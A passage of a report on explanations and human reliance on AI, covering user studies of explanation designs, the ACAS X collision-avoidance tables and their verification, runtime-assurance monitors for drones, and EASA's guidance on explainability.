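The same value, 38.26, appears in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), a study of loan applications. The study had 306 participants in five groups, and the same rough calculation gives about 38. One group had no explanation, another had a dashboard, and a third had a language model.

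For each of five measures, both papers report these three groups' means and standard deviations, along with one test value. Of these 35 figures, 33 are identical. The exceptions are the mean accuracies of the dashboard and language-model groups, which are 0.74 and 0.71 in the drone paper but 0.65 and 0.63 in the loan study. Two experiments with different people and tasks would practically never match this closely by chance. Nguyen and colleagues don't cite the loan study or explain the match. The match may come from an error in preparing the table, but finding out would require the original data.

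The two figures that differ also fit poorly with the rest. If each audit was a choice between accepting and rejecting the system's verdict, agreement of 0.89 and accuracy of 0.71 imply that the average person in the language-model group ended up rejecting 1.2 of the six wrong verdicts. But with a resistance of 0.11, they could have kept at most about 0.7 correct rejections, even if they had initially rejected all six. The remaining rejections would have to come from people who accepted a wrong verdict and then rejected it after using the language model. With the loan study's accuracy of 0.63, the same calculation gives 0.4 rejections, which is within the 0.7 limit.

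Unless the researchers can explain the match, the drone figures shouldn't count as separate evidence of how people respond to intrusion alerts. The loan study fully documents where its figures came from, so it is better evidence of the effects of dashboards and language models, although its participants were judging loans.

### More explanation and less resistance

In the loan study, people recruited online decided whether ten applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts such as income and the size of the loan. They then saw the AI's advice, which was right for seven applicants, and could change their decision. Besides the three groups already mentioned, one group had a scripted chat, and another had a version that also addressed the reasons they had given for their first decision. The explanations included a path through a decision tree, which is a rule, but people saw it alongside four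 other kinds of explanation, so the study can't isolate its effect.

Because each loan had only two possible answers, the average agreement and accuracy determine how often each group accepted right and wrong advice.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted correct advice** | 76% | 86% | 87% |
| **Accepted wrong advice** | 70% | 85% | 93% |

Even without explanations, people barely distinguished correct advice from wrong advice. The dashboard led them to accept more of both. With the language model, they accepted wrong advice more often than correct advice, perhaps because the three wrong recommendations happened to look plausible.

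Lack of time doesn't explain this, since people with the language model spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for those without explanations. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. In support of this, the language-model group was worst at naming the facts that most affected the AI's output.

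The resistance figures are less certain than they look. There were only three wrong recommendations, so each person's score came from at most three decisions. The researchers also added the language-model group later, outside their preregistered plan. But resistance was also low with the scripted chats (0.23 and 0.26) and the dashboard (0.29), so the drop from 0.57 doesn't depend on the language model.

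Natural-language explanations don't always do this much harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without them and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points overall, but they didn't help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

### Rules compared with examples

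The insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues tested rules directly, comparing them with examples. Each example described one past case in which the same advice was right and another in which different advice was right. Each of the two experiments had 45 people in three groups, which received rules, examples or no explanation.

The first experiment tested understanding. Participants saw 18 situations with the system's advice, then predicted the advice for 30 new ones and named the factor that would decide it. The rules helped people name the deciding factor, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions. People who had seen rules also felt more strongly that they understood the system than people who had seen no explanations. But across all participants, this feeling was unrelated to performance on either task.

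In the second experiment, the system used partly wrong rules. For example, people needed a higher dose above 26 °C, but the system's threshold was 31 °C. Participants first made 18 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right. The system was correct in 12 of these cases. Participants then made 30 decisions without feedback.

A rule could in principle reveal this kind of mistake. If the screen showed that the system would advise a higher dose only above 31 °C, a participant who had learned that people need a higher dose at 28 °C could reject the advice. An example from a 33 °C day would not show the threshold. But participants who saw rules did not make significantly more correct decisions than those who saw no explanations. With about 15 participants in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

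There is strong evidence that explanations using examples led people to follow the advice more often (p < 0.001). The evidence for rules is borderline (p = 0.049) and depends on excluding one person in the rules group, who followed only a third of the advice. The measure includes both right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from following wrong advice.

A later experiment suggests that rules may be less risky than examples. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Cau and colleagues in which people made stock-trading decisions with an AI's help. When the AI was confident but wrong, people overrelied on it more often with examples than with rules or feature attributions. This fits van der Waa and colleagues' original expectation that examples would be more persuasive than rules.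 The article also notes that few studies have tested rules, since most have used attributions or examples.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Nguyen and colleagues recommend cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think before they accept an answer. For example, they suggest that when the system's confidence is low, operators should have to match the AI's claim to a trend in the graphs before confirming a countermeasure. Like DroneResponse's confidence threshold, this check would miss mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

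Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. In one design, people decided first and could revise their choice after seeing the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

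When the AI was wrong, its list of recognised ingredients left out the one with the most carbohydrate. Anyone who compared the list with the photo could have noticed this. The researchers report these results for choosing the ingredient when the AI was wrong:

| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose the correct ingredient** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
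| **Followed the wrong advice** | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs therefore helped, but people still did much better on these meals with no AI at all. Accuracy across all the meals was about the same with the designs (57%) as without them (56%), so the designs must also have led people to make fewer correct choices when the AI was right.

People also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who reported more trust in the AI tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a designer who chose the screen with the highest trust ratings might well end up with the less safe one.

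The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of deciding first on its own. The loan study suggests that deciding first isn't enough, since every participant did so before seeing the advice, and those with the language model still gave up 89% of their correct first decisions when the advice was wrong. The scripted chat that addressed people's own reasons did not produce significantly more appropriate reliance than the ordinary chat. Nguyen and colleagues report that they also recorded decisions before and after people used the explanations, so their experiment already included a form of the remedy they recommend.

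Having auditors decide first is still useful because employers can compare their recorded first and final decisions, calculate how often they abandon correct ones, and train them accordingly. During a flight, an operator with enough time could perhaps describe what a video shows before seeing the drone's label. This might have helped the DroneResponse experts who accepted a false detection.

### Making mistakes cheap to find

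Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefits, even if not consciously. They may accept wrong advice if checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task themselves. For example, an AI might explain its estimate of a meal's calories by listing an estimate for each ingredient. To check the list, the user has to estimate every ingredient, which is about as much work as estimating the whole meal.

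Suppose one intrusion verdict in ten is wrong, and each mistake an auditor misses causes 20 minutes of work later. If checking catches every mistake, it prevents an average of two minutes of later work per verdict, so it saves time only if each check takes less than two minutes. If one verdict in 100 is wrong, the limit falls to 12 seconds. A more accurate system therefore needs explanations that are quicker to check.

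Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in easy mazes, but reduced it in harder ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to understand, or when they could earn more money for a correct answer. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

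These results may help explain why explanations failed in other experiments. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that feature attributions have rarely led to appropriate reliance. An attribution describes what influenced the AI, so an auditor can learn that packet rate mattered most and still not know whether an attack took place. A maze solution is unusually easy to check because anyone can follow the proposed route, but an intrusion log may contain no similar proof that an alert is correct.

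The interface can at least show the evidence next to the claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to look at the evidence.

Rules could make some of this checking quick. Suppose an alert comes with the rule "if the satellite position and the motion sensors' estimate differ by more than 50 metres, then report spoofing". The screen could show both tracks on a map, and the auditor would see within seconds whether they were more than 50 metres apart.

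Checking whether 50 metres is the right threshold is harder. Errors in motion sensors build up during a flight, so a gap of 60 metres might be suspicious after two minutes but normal after 20. An auditor who confirmed only that the gap exceeded 50 metres would accept the false alert at 20 minutes, just as someone in the insulin study could accept a threshold of 31 °C. To judge the threshold, the auditor would need to know how large the gap usually gets on flights of that length without an attack.

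## Collision avoidance without readable rules: ACAS X

Engineers and regulators often want explanations because they expect them to make drones safer. The argument has four premises:

1. Unsafe behaviour has causes that people can find by inspecting the system.
2. An explanation reveals those causes.
3. Someone who reads the explanation can act on it in time.
4. The resulting correction lowers the risk.

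All four premises can hold before a flight, as when an engineer notices that the search drone's mist rule doesn't account for power lines and adds a check. But any of them can fail. LETHA's designers could not have found its missing rule by reading the existing ones. The delivery drone wrongly registered the charging pad as free, and its explanation repeated the error. An operator may have only ten seconds to stop a descent. And a drone that climbs to avoid a power line may enter the path of a rescue helicopter.

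Even when all four hold, other methods might reduce the risk at least as much. Airborne collision avoidance is a useful test because engineers replaced a system of written rules with a table that nobody can read, and compared the two.

### The hand-written rules of TCAS II

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, trace its adoption to a collision over Cerritos, California, that killed 82 people in 1986. The US Congress then made TCAS compulsory, and large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide now have to carry it. The main version, TCAS II, works roughly as follows:

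1. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and estimates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be.
2. If both the time and the distance are small, it decides to alert the pilot.
3. It simulates a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, and picks the direction that gives more separation.
4. It picks the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough separation.

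An engineer could explain most advisories in these terms. But the full logic has many more rules to allow for sensor errors, differences between pilots and encounters with several aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) describes some as rules "whose justification has been lost". An engineer quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said only a small set of people really understood the pseudocode, the structured text that specifies the logic. Most engineers could therefore see what a rule did without knowing why it was there or what else would change if they edited it.

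TCAS II has readable rules, but it still needed testing. Version 7 contained more than 300 changes, and *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7 Volume I* (1999) assessed it with about two million simulated encounters.

The rules did help engineers learn from an accident. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended on the instructions of an air traffic controller. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the logic did not allow it. Engineers later developed a change to the logic for this situation, so all four premises held for future flights. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue, however, that the underlying weakness was assuming that pilots would respond predictably, and that correcting it required a new design.

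TCAS also produced too many alerts. In some situations, more than 80% of them occurred during normal procedures with no risk of collision. Kuchar and Drumm (2007) warn in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* that false alarms may lead pilots to lose trust in the system and ignore it.

### ACAS X and its versions for drones

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) replaces most of the written rules with a table that a computer calculates in advance. According to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, the Xa version is for commercial aircraft, Xr for helicopters, Xu for large drones and sXu for small ones.

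*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA, a US organisation that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. RTCA published DO-386, the standard for ACAS Xu, in December 2020, according to sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021). RTCA worked with the standards organisation ASTM International on ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. ASTM's specification, *F3442/F3442M-23* (2023), uses ACAS sXu as its reference architecture. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE publishes industry position report on ACAS sXu standard* describes how EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, has since assessed whether sXu could operate in the European Union.

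TCAS II only tells pilots to climb or descend, but ACAS Xu can also tell a drone to turn. Its horizontal logic has five options: no turn, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees a second). It chooses among them using seven pieces of information:

- the distance to the other aircraft
- the direction of the other aircraft
- the other aircraft's heading
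- the drone's speed
- the other aircraft's speed
- the time until the two are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advisory

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each previous advisory, with nearly 90 million situations in each. Reading all five at one situation per second, without a break, would take about 14 years.

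### Why "it cost least" is not a usable reason

Designers assign a large cost to a near-collision and small costs to advisories, since each one disturbs the flight. (A near-collision usually means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, or about 150 and 30 metres.) The computer then calculates the expected cost of each advisory in each situation:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

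Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of advisory $a$ in situation $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the advisory leads to situation $s'$. The last term is the cost of the best advisory in that next situation. The calculation starts at the moment of a possible collision, when the outcome is known, and works backwards. Kochenderfer and colleagues' early version took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a 300-megabyte table.

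During flight, the system estimates its situation every second and looks up the costs. Suppose that a drone is approaching a light aircraft, that a near-collision costs 1,000, a weak turn 1 and a strong turn 3, and that no further advisories follow.

| Advisory | Chance of a near-collision | Cost of that risk | Cost of the turn | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No turn** | 2.0% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
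| **Weak left** | 0.9% | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **Weak right** | 0.4% | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Strong left** | 0.5% | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| **Strong right** | 0.3% | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The system picks the weak right turn because it has the lowest expected cost. That explanation is accurate, but the operator can't check it against anything they know or use it to predict when the advice will change. The stored table has only the last column, so they also can't see that a strong right turn would be slightly safer.

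The choice depends on the costs the designers set as well as on the aircraft. If they had set the cost of a near-collision above 2,000, the strong right turn would have had the lowest expected cost. As with LETHA's scoring, a decision depends partly on numbers that the operator never sees.

Designers could store the risk separately and show a message such as "turning right cuts the risk of a near-collision from 2% to 0.4%". The operator would then know what the turn is for, but would still have to take both percentages on trust.

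Engineers can learn more by plotting part of the table. Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted a simplified version in which each advisory depends on the height difference between the aircraft and the time to a possible collision. The plot shows no alert in the last 5 seconds because the model assumes the pilot needs 5 seconds to respond. It also shows a delay when the aircraft are at nearly the same height, since waiting may reveal which one will end up above the other. This delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, but engineers could find the reason for it in the model and its costs.

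The new design also changed who could understand the system. Jestin and Manfredi (2016) cite concerns in a 2014 RTCA report about a knowledge gap between experts on the older system and the developers of ACAS X. ACAS X also retains some conventional logic. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) notes that the system combines values from neighbouring table entries and uses heuristics when choosing an advisory.

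### Evidence from simulated and real flights

Because nobody could approve the table by reading it, the developers measured how it performed. Kochenderfer and colleagues used four kinds of test:

- radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert
- random encounters from a statistical model of US airspace
- simulations of particular procedures, such as landings on parallel runways
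- unlikely encounters that are especially hard to resolve

Experts reviewed the results and adjusted the system over six rounds. In the final simulations, the risk of a near-collision with ACAS X was 4.8% of the risk with no system at all, compared with 9.0% for TCAS. ACAS X therefore removed almost half of the risk that remained with TCAS, and it issued 40% fewer alerts. (The paper also gives the improvement in safety as 54%, which appears to be the new risk as a share of the old one.)

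However, ACAS X issued over a third more alerts than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways. The developers traced this to the model, which did not explicitly include such approaches. They found the cause by comparing results across procedures and checking what the model had left out, without reading the table.

Simulation gives weaker evidence about very rare events. If a fault never appears in $n$ random encounters, engineers can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about $3/n$ of them. After 1.5 million encounters without a fault, the limit is two in a million. This limit applies only to encounters like the simulated ones. If the airspace model contains no gliders, simulating more encounters won't show how the system responds to one.

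Flight tests can expose problems that a simulation leaves out, such as a faulty connection between a sensor and the software. In 2012, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning a first flight test of the ACAS X logic, partly to find out whether crews found its alerts suitable. *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2018) reports that the small-drone version first flew at Griffiss Airport in New York State. But test teams can fly only a tiny fraction of the encounters they can simulate, so flight tests can't measure a risk of a few in a million.

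### Proofs about networks that imitate the table

The tables for ACAS Xu may be too large for the certified computers on a drone, so researchers have trained neural networks to imitate them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a set of 45 networks that needed less than 3 megabytes of memory, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the original table.

A network can give a wrong answer for inputs that fall between the table's entries. Katz and colleagues built an SMT solver for neural networks to find such errors by searching for inputs that violate a stated property. Each network has 300 units that either pass on their input or output zero. If the solver assumes one of these behaviors for every unit, the network becomes a set of linear equations. There are $2^{300}$ combinations, too many to try, so the solver makes an assumption about a unit only when it can't make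 progress otherwise.

Boniol and colleagues later checked properties from the same study on the tables themselves. Four kinds of result show how the networks compare with the tables.

| Property | Networks (Katz and colleagues) | Tables (Boniol and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| **If the other aircraft is directly ahead, always advise a turn (two versions)** | Held for all 42 networks tested | Held for all five |
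| **If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn** | Held for the one network tested | Failed for two of five |
| **If the aircraft are far apart in height, never advise a strong turn** | No answer within the time limit for the one network tested | Failed for two of five |
| **If they are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, advise no turn or another weak left** | Failed for the one network tested | Held for the one table it applies to |

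In the last case, the solver found a real error in how the network imitated the table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The second row is not a contradiction, because Katz and colleagues tested only one network, which covers a single previous advisory. It shows that a proof about part of a system may not hold for the rest.

A network can also fail a property because the property itself is wrong. Another property required that "no turn" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 networks, but the researchers decided this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. Boniol and colleagues similarly ask whether the table or the stated properties should define correct behaviour. Until engineers answer that question, they can't know whether a correction would lower the risk.

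Katz and colleagues' solver rounds numbers as it calculates, so its proofs aren't completely guaranteed to be correct. As with the drone in the flight corridor, even a correct proof about the advice doesn't guarantee a safe path. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) describes a way to analyse a network together with the aircraft's motion, but its collision-avoidance example is a simplified system in which the other aircraft always flies level.

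Boniol and colleagues also measured how well five of the networks imitated the tables. The networks gave the same advice as the tables in 92% to 99% of the situations that required no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those that required one. Mistakes matter most when a turn is required, and a surrogate can be least faithful in such critical situations. Some of the disagreement may come from changes to the tables, since the networks predate RTCA's publication of the standard.

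Boniol and colleagues therefore compressed the tables without a neural network. They converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a series of yes-no questions in which different routes can share later questions. Each diagram takes up less than 3 megabytes and gives exactly the same advice as its table. A diagram can handle only one other aircraft at a time, because it stores the chosen advisory without the costs that ACAS Xu needs to account for several threats together.

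Such a diagram is formally a set of if-then rules with perfect fidelity. But the one that applies after a strong right turn has almost 484,000 questions and answers, so no person could read it. A computer can still check whether a property holds in every situation in the table, and produce an example where it fails. Engineers can therefore verify a controller thoroughly even when they can't understand it as a whole.

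### Sorting near-collisions into readable groups

Rules can also describe the situations in which an unreadable system fails. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, applied this idea to 10,000 simulated encounters from tests of an ACAS X prototype. Of these encounters, 863 ended in a near-collision. The data for each encounter consisted of 77 variables, recorded once a second for 50 seconds.

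They sorted the encounters with decision trees whose conditions can refer to time, such as "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding". An ordinary tree would have to test a particular second, and could miss the same event three seconds later. A search algorithm chose each condition by how well it separated near-collisions from other encounters, with a penalty for long conditions.

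One of the resulting trees put the near-collisions into six groups, including these three:

- The aircraft were safely separated in height until one suddenly climbed or descended towards the other. Lee and colleagues doubt that any reasonable system could prevent this, and pilots rarely fly so aggressively.
- The aircraft crossed in height and seemed to be moving apart, then turned back towards each other. ACAS X had held back its alert to avoid a false alarm.
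- The aircraft crossed in height while one pilot was still reacting to an advisory. When the pilots followed their advisories, they brought the aircraft closer together.

Engineers can act on these descriptions, and the ACAS X team used the results during development. The second group also shows why the fourth premise needs its own evidence. Alerting earlier might prevent some of these near-collisions but produce more false alarms, which might lead pilots to ignore more alerts. Engineers would have to simulate the change to find out whether it lowered the overall risk.

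The groups are incomplete. The published averages imply that the trees recognised about 84% of near-collisions, and that about 27% of their near-collision labels were wrong. The encounters also came from stress tests, so the size of a group doesn't show how common that kind of near-collision is in real flights.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Engineers can also limit the harm from a controller they don't understand. In runtime assurance, a simple monitor checks the complex controller in flight and switches to a simple backup when the drone gets too close to danger. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch to the backup.

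Suppose a neural network flies a drone towards a building at 10 metres per second. The backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so the drone needs 10 metres to stop. It travels another metre between the monitor's checks and 2 metres before braking starts, and its estimated position may be wrong by 2 metres. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup when the building is 15 metres away.

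The operator could then read "braking because the building is within 15 metres". This would accurately explain the braking, even though nobody knows why the network flew towards the building. Engineers could later use a record of these interventions to look for the cause.

The guarantee depends on the numbers being right. A strong tailwind could lengthen the stopping distance, and the monitor can't react to a building that its sensors miss. The guarantee also requires a safe backup. Stopping in mid-air protects a drone from a building, but not from an aircraft flying towards it. If engineers make the monitor very cautious, it may interrupt the mission so often that operators want to switch it off.

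Researchers have proposed a related arrangement for ACAS X, called a Safety Net, in which a neural network gives the advice in most situations and the drone keeps the original table entries for situations where the network is unreliable. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that this saves memory and, unlike a network alone, preserves the correct table values. Boniol and colleagues put the memory for one table at 65 megabytes or more with a Safety Net, compared with half a megabyte for the networks alone. A Safety Net ensures that the advice matches the table, so it also reproduces any errors in the table.

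### When performance evidence is enough

ACAS X is unusually well suited to testing. It has a few inputs and a short list of actions, and engineers agree on what counts as a near-collision. Decades of radar data show how aircraft move. Under these conditions, a large reduction in simulated risk is better evidence of safety than a set of rules that an engineer finds sensible.

The search drone's task is much more open-ended. Its designers can't list every object that might resemble a missing person, or every reason an operator might have for wanting the drone to stay high. A simulation can include only the situations the designers think of, and an operator who reads the drone's explanation may know of others.

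Explanations also matter more when a person has to decide whether to intervene. But a pilot who receives an instruction from TCAS or ACAS X has too little time to weigh the reasons for it. Before the instruction, information about the other aircraft may be more useful than an explanation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has recommended that spoken traffic alerts include the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height, and whether it is climbing or descending. This would help pilots find the aircraft but wouldn't explain how the system works.

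An airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C., on 29 January 2025. The NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reports that ACAS Xa's alerts were better than those of TCAS II. According to The Air Current, the board also recommended for the first time that the FAA make ACAS X compulsory.

Even so, ACAS Xa would not have told the airliner's crew to climb or descend. An FAA official quoted in FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* explained that both systems suppress these instructions at low heights, so the crew would have received only a traffic alert. Because this limit is a simple threshold, investigators could identify it and suggest lowering it for ACAS Xa.

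If the table itself had given poor advice, investigators would have needed a record of the sensor readings, the system's estimate of the situation and the exact version of the table. They could then have reproduced the decision and changed one input at a time until the advice changed. That takes far longer than a pilot has during an encounter, but it could show whether a small sensor error had been enough to reverse the advised turn.

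## What European aviation rules ask of explanations

Investigators need records to reproduce a drone's decision after an accident, and its designers have to plan for those records long before. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, wants designers of AI systems to plan both these records and what users will see during operation. So far, EASA has set out these expectations in non-binding guidance and a proposal that is also not binding.

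EASA distinguishes explanations by audience. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) lists one kind for developers, one for end users, and one for the people who later handle governance and maintenance. EASA's guidance groups explanations for developers and later reviewers under "development and post-ops" explainability, and those for users under operational explainability.

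### Guidance, proposals and law

| Text | Date | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concept Paper, Issue 2** | March 2024 | Guidance | Machine learning that assists people or works with them |
| **NPA 2025-07** | November 2025 | Proposed specifications | General requirements for AI that assists people or works with them |
| **Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3** | June 2026 | Draft guidance | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
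| **Second proposal** | Planned for 2026 | Not published by 10 September 2026 | Links the general requirements to particular aviation rules |
| **EU AI Act** | In force since August 2024, amended in July 2026 | Law | Affects drones mainly through aviation law |

EASA wrote Issue 2 to show companies early what it might expect when they apply for approval. It says the paper is neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and following it doesn't guarantee approval. Issue 3 matters for drones because many of their controllers, including the network built by He and colleagues, are trained with reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft of Issue 3 until 12 August.

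A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft that EASA publishes for comment before it changes its rules. EASA intends NPA 2025-07 as a general framework that it can later extend to more areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that a second NPA will link this framework to existing aviation regulations. Until then, the specifications are not part of the rules that drone makers must follow.

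Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had still not released it by 10 September. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its replies.

### How much the software decides alone

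EASA's demands depend partly on how much authority the software has. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels, and a search drone could be designed for any of them.

| Level | Role of the software | Search drone |
|---|---|---|
| **0. Information automation** | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Records visibility along the route |
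| **1. Assistance** | Supports a person who decides | Suggests a descent, which the operator flies |
| **2. Cooperation or collaboration** | Decides or acts under human oversight | Descends unless the operator stops it |
| **3. Advanced automation** | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Searches the hillside and reports what it finds |

The drone that descends into mist without being told to is at Level 2, because the operator is watching and can overrule it.

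At Level 3, the user may be remote or absent. Every drone operator is some distance from the drone, so "remote" has a narrower meaning here. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the opening chapters of Issue 3, explains that at Level 3A a person steps in only when the system alerts them. At Level 3B, nobody is involved, and a separate "operational oversight system" can do the monitoring instead of a person.

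An operator who has been watching the search drone knows that it was at 60 metres in clear air a minute ago. For someone who turns to it only because of an alert, the explanation has to include where the drone is, what it is doing, what they must decide and how long they have. If the alert comes as the descent begins, they have ten seconds. A designer could make the drone hold its height until the person responds, as long as hovering in mist is safe.

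When no person is involved in a flight, an explanation given during it cannot prevent an accident. Engineers have to discover before take-off that the check for power lines is missing. Investigators need a record of both the drone and its oversight system so that, if the drone hits a line, they can find out why the oversight system let the descent continue.

The declared level may also differ from what happens in practice. In the FleetScape experiment, pilots who were supposed to be supervising mostly reacted to alerts once they had more than ten drones, so their work resembled remote oversight. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For a fleet, that means testing with the largest number of drones one person will supervise.

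### What engineers and investigators should receive

In Issue 2, EASA asks designers to list the people other than users who need to understand the system, along with their expertise. Designers must then work out what each group needs to know and choose a method that provides it. An engineer working on the search drone might need to see how the commanded height changes as visibility varies from 0 to 500 metres, while an investigator needs to understand the command given at one particular second.

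Different methods suit these needs. An extracted decision tree describes the controller's behaviour in general, while a feature attribution describes a single output.

EASA also wants the system to indicate its confidence in its output during operation, and to check that its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within stated limits. The limits on inputs come from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the AI component is supposed to work. If designers tested the search drone's vision model in visibility of 30 to 500 metres, a reading of 12 metres should produce a warning.

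Issue 2 covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their range, because a combination of readings can be new to the software even when each reading is within its limits. The drone, for example, may have flown in mist and in strong wind many times but almost never in both at once, because mist is more common in calm air.

The results of this monitoring should go in the record that investigators will use. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies EASA's guidance to AI agents in a simulation of UK air traffic. It calls for such logs to cover the whole simulation, contain the information people need to identify deviations, and be easy for those people to retrieve.

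For the descent into mist, a useful record would include:

- the camera images, the visibility estimate and the other sensor readings, with their times
- the version of the controller and the rule or command it produced
- the confidence figure and any warning that a reading was outside its limits
- what the operator's screen showed, and what the operator pressed

The system also has to save its readings often enough. If it saved them every ten seconds, it might record the drone at 60 metres and then at 30, and investigators couldn't tell whether the power line had appeared in the camera image in time for the drone to avoid it.

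### What the operator should receive

For operational explainability, designers first decide which outputs need an explanation. A drone may correct its height hundreds of times on a flight, and an operator who received a reason for each correction could miss the one that mattered. For outputs that do need an explanation, EASA's objectives in Issue 2 come down to the following:

- The explanation is clear and has only one possible meaning.
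- The user can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate.
- The level of detail suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise. If users can adjust it, they should be able to choose how much they see.
- It arrives at a time that suits the urgency of the situation.
- The user can ask for more.
- It is valid.
- The user receives warnings of unsafe operating conditions in time to act, and training in how to respond to the system's monitoring.

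The second objective is the most demanding. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* mentions goals among the information EASA expects. Issue 2 also suggests telling users what circumstances the software considered, what trade-offs it made, and where its data came from. For the search drone, that could mean explaining that it is trading height for a clearer view and that the visibility figure comes from its camera rather than a weather station.

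A familiar format can convey much of this quickly. Air traffic controllers note each flight's details and their plan for it on strips, and the UK simulation project proposes presenting its AI agents' plans in the same form. For a drone operator, the equivalent might be a line on the map showing the planned descent and any obstacles along it.

The objectives can conflict, because an explanation that gives the goal, the visibility and its source, and the trade-off may take longer to read than the descent takes to fly. The designer can shorten the message or give the operator more time. If a search drone announced its descent ten seconds before starting, the operator would have twice as long to read the message, but the drone would lose ten seconds of searching.

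### Whether the displayed rule would be enough

Suppose the screen shows the rule "if visibility is below 50 metres and a search is under way, then descend and slow", and the controller actually followed it.

| Person | What the rule provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer** | One part of the controller's logic | How it interacts with other rules, the conditions tested, and how accurate the visibility estimate is |
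| **Operator** | The condition and the action | The planned height, the current reading and its source, and whether the software has checked for obstacles |
| **Investigator** | The rule, if the software logged it | The readings, the monitoring results, and what the operator saw and did |

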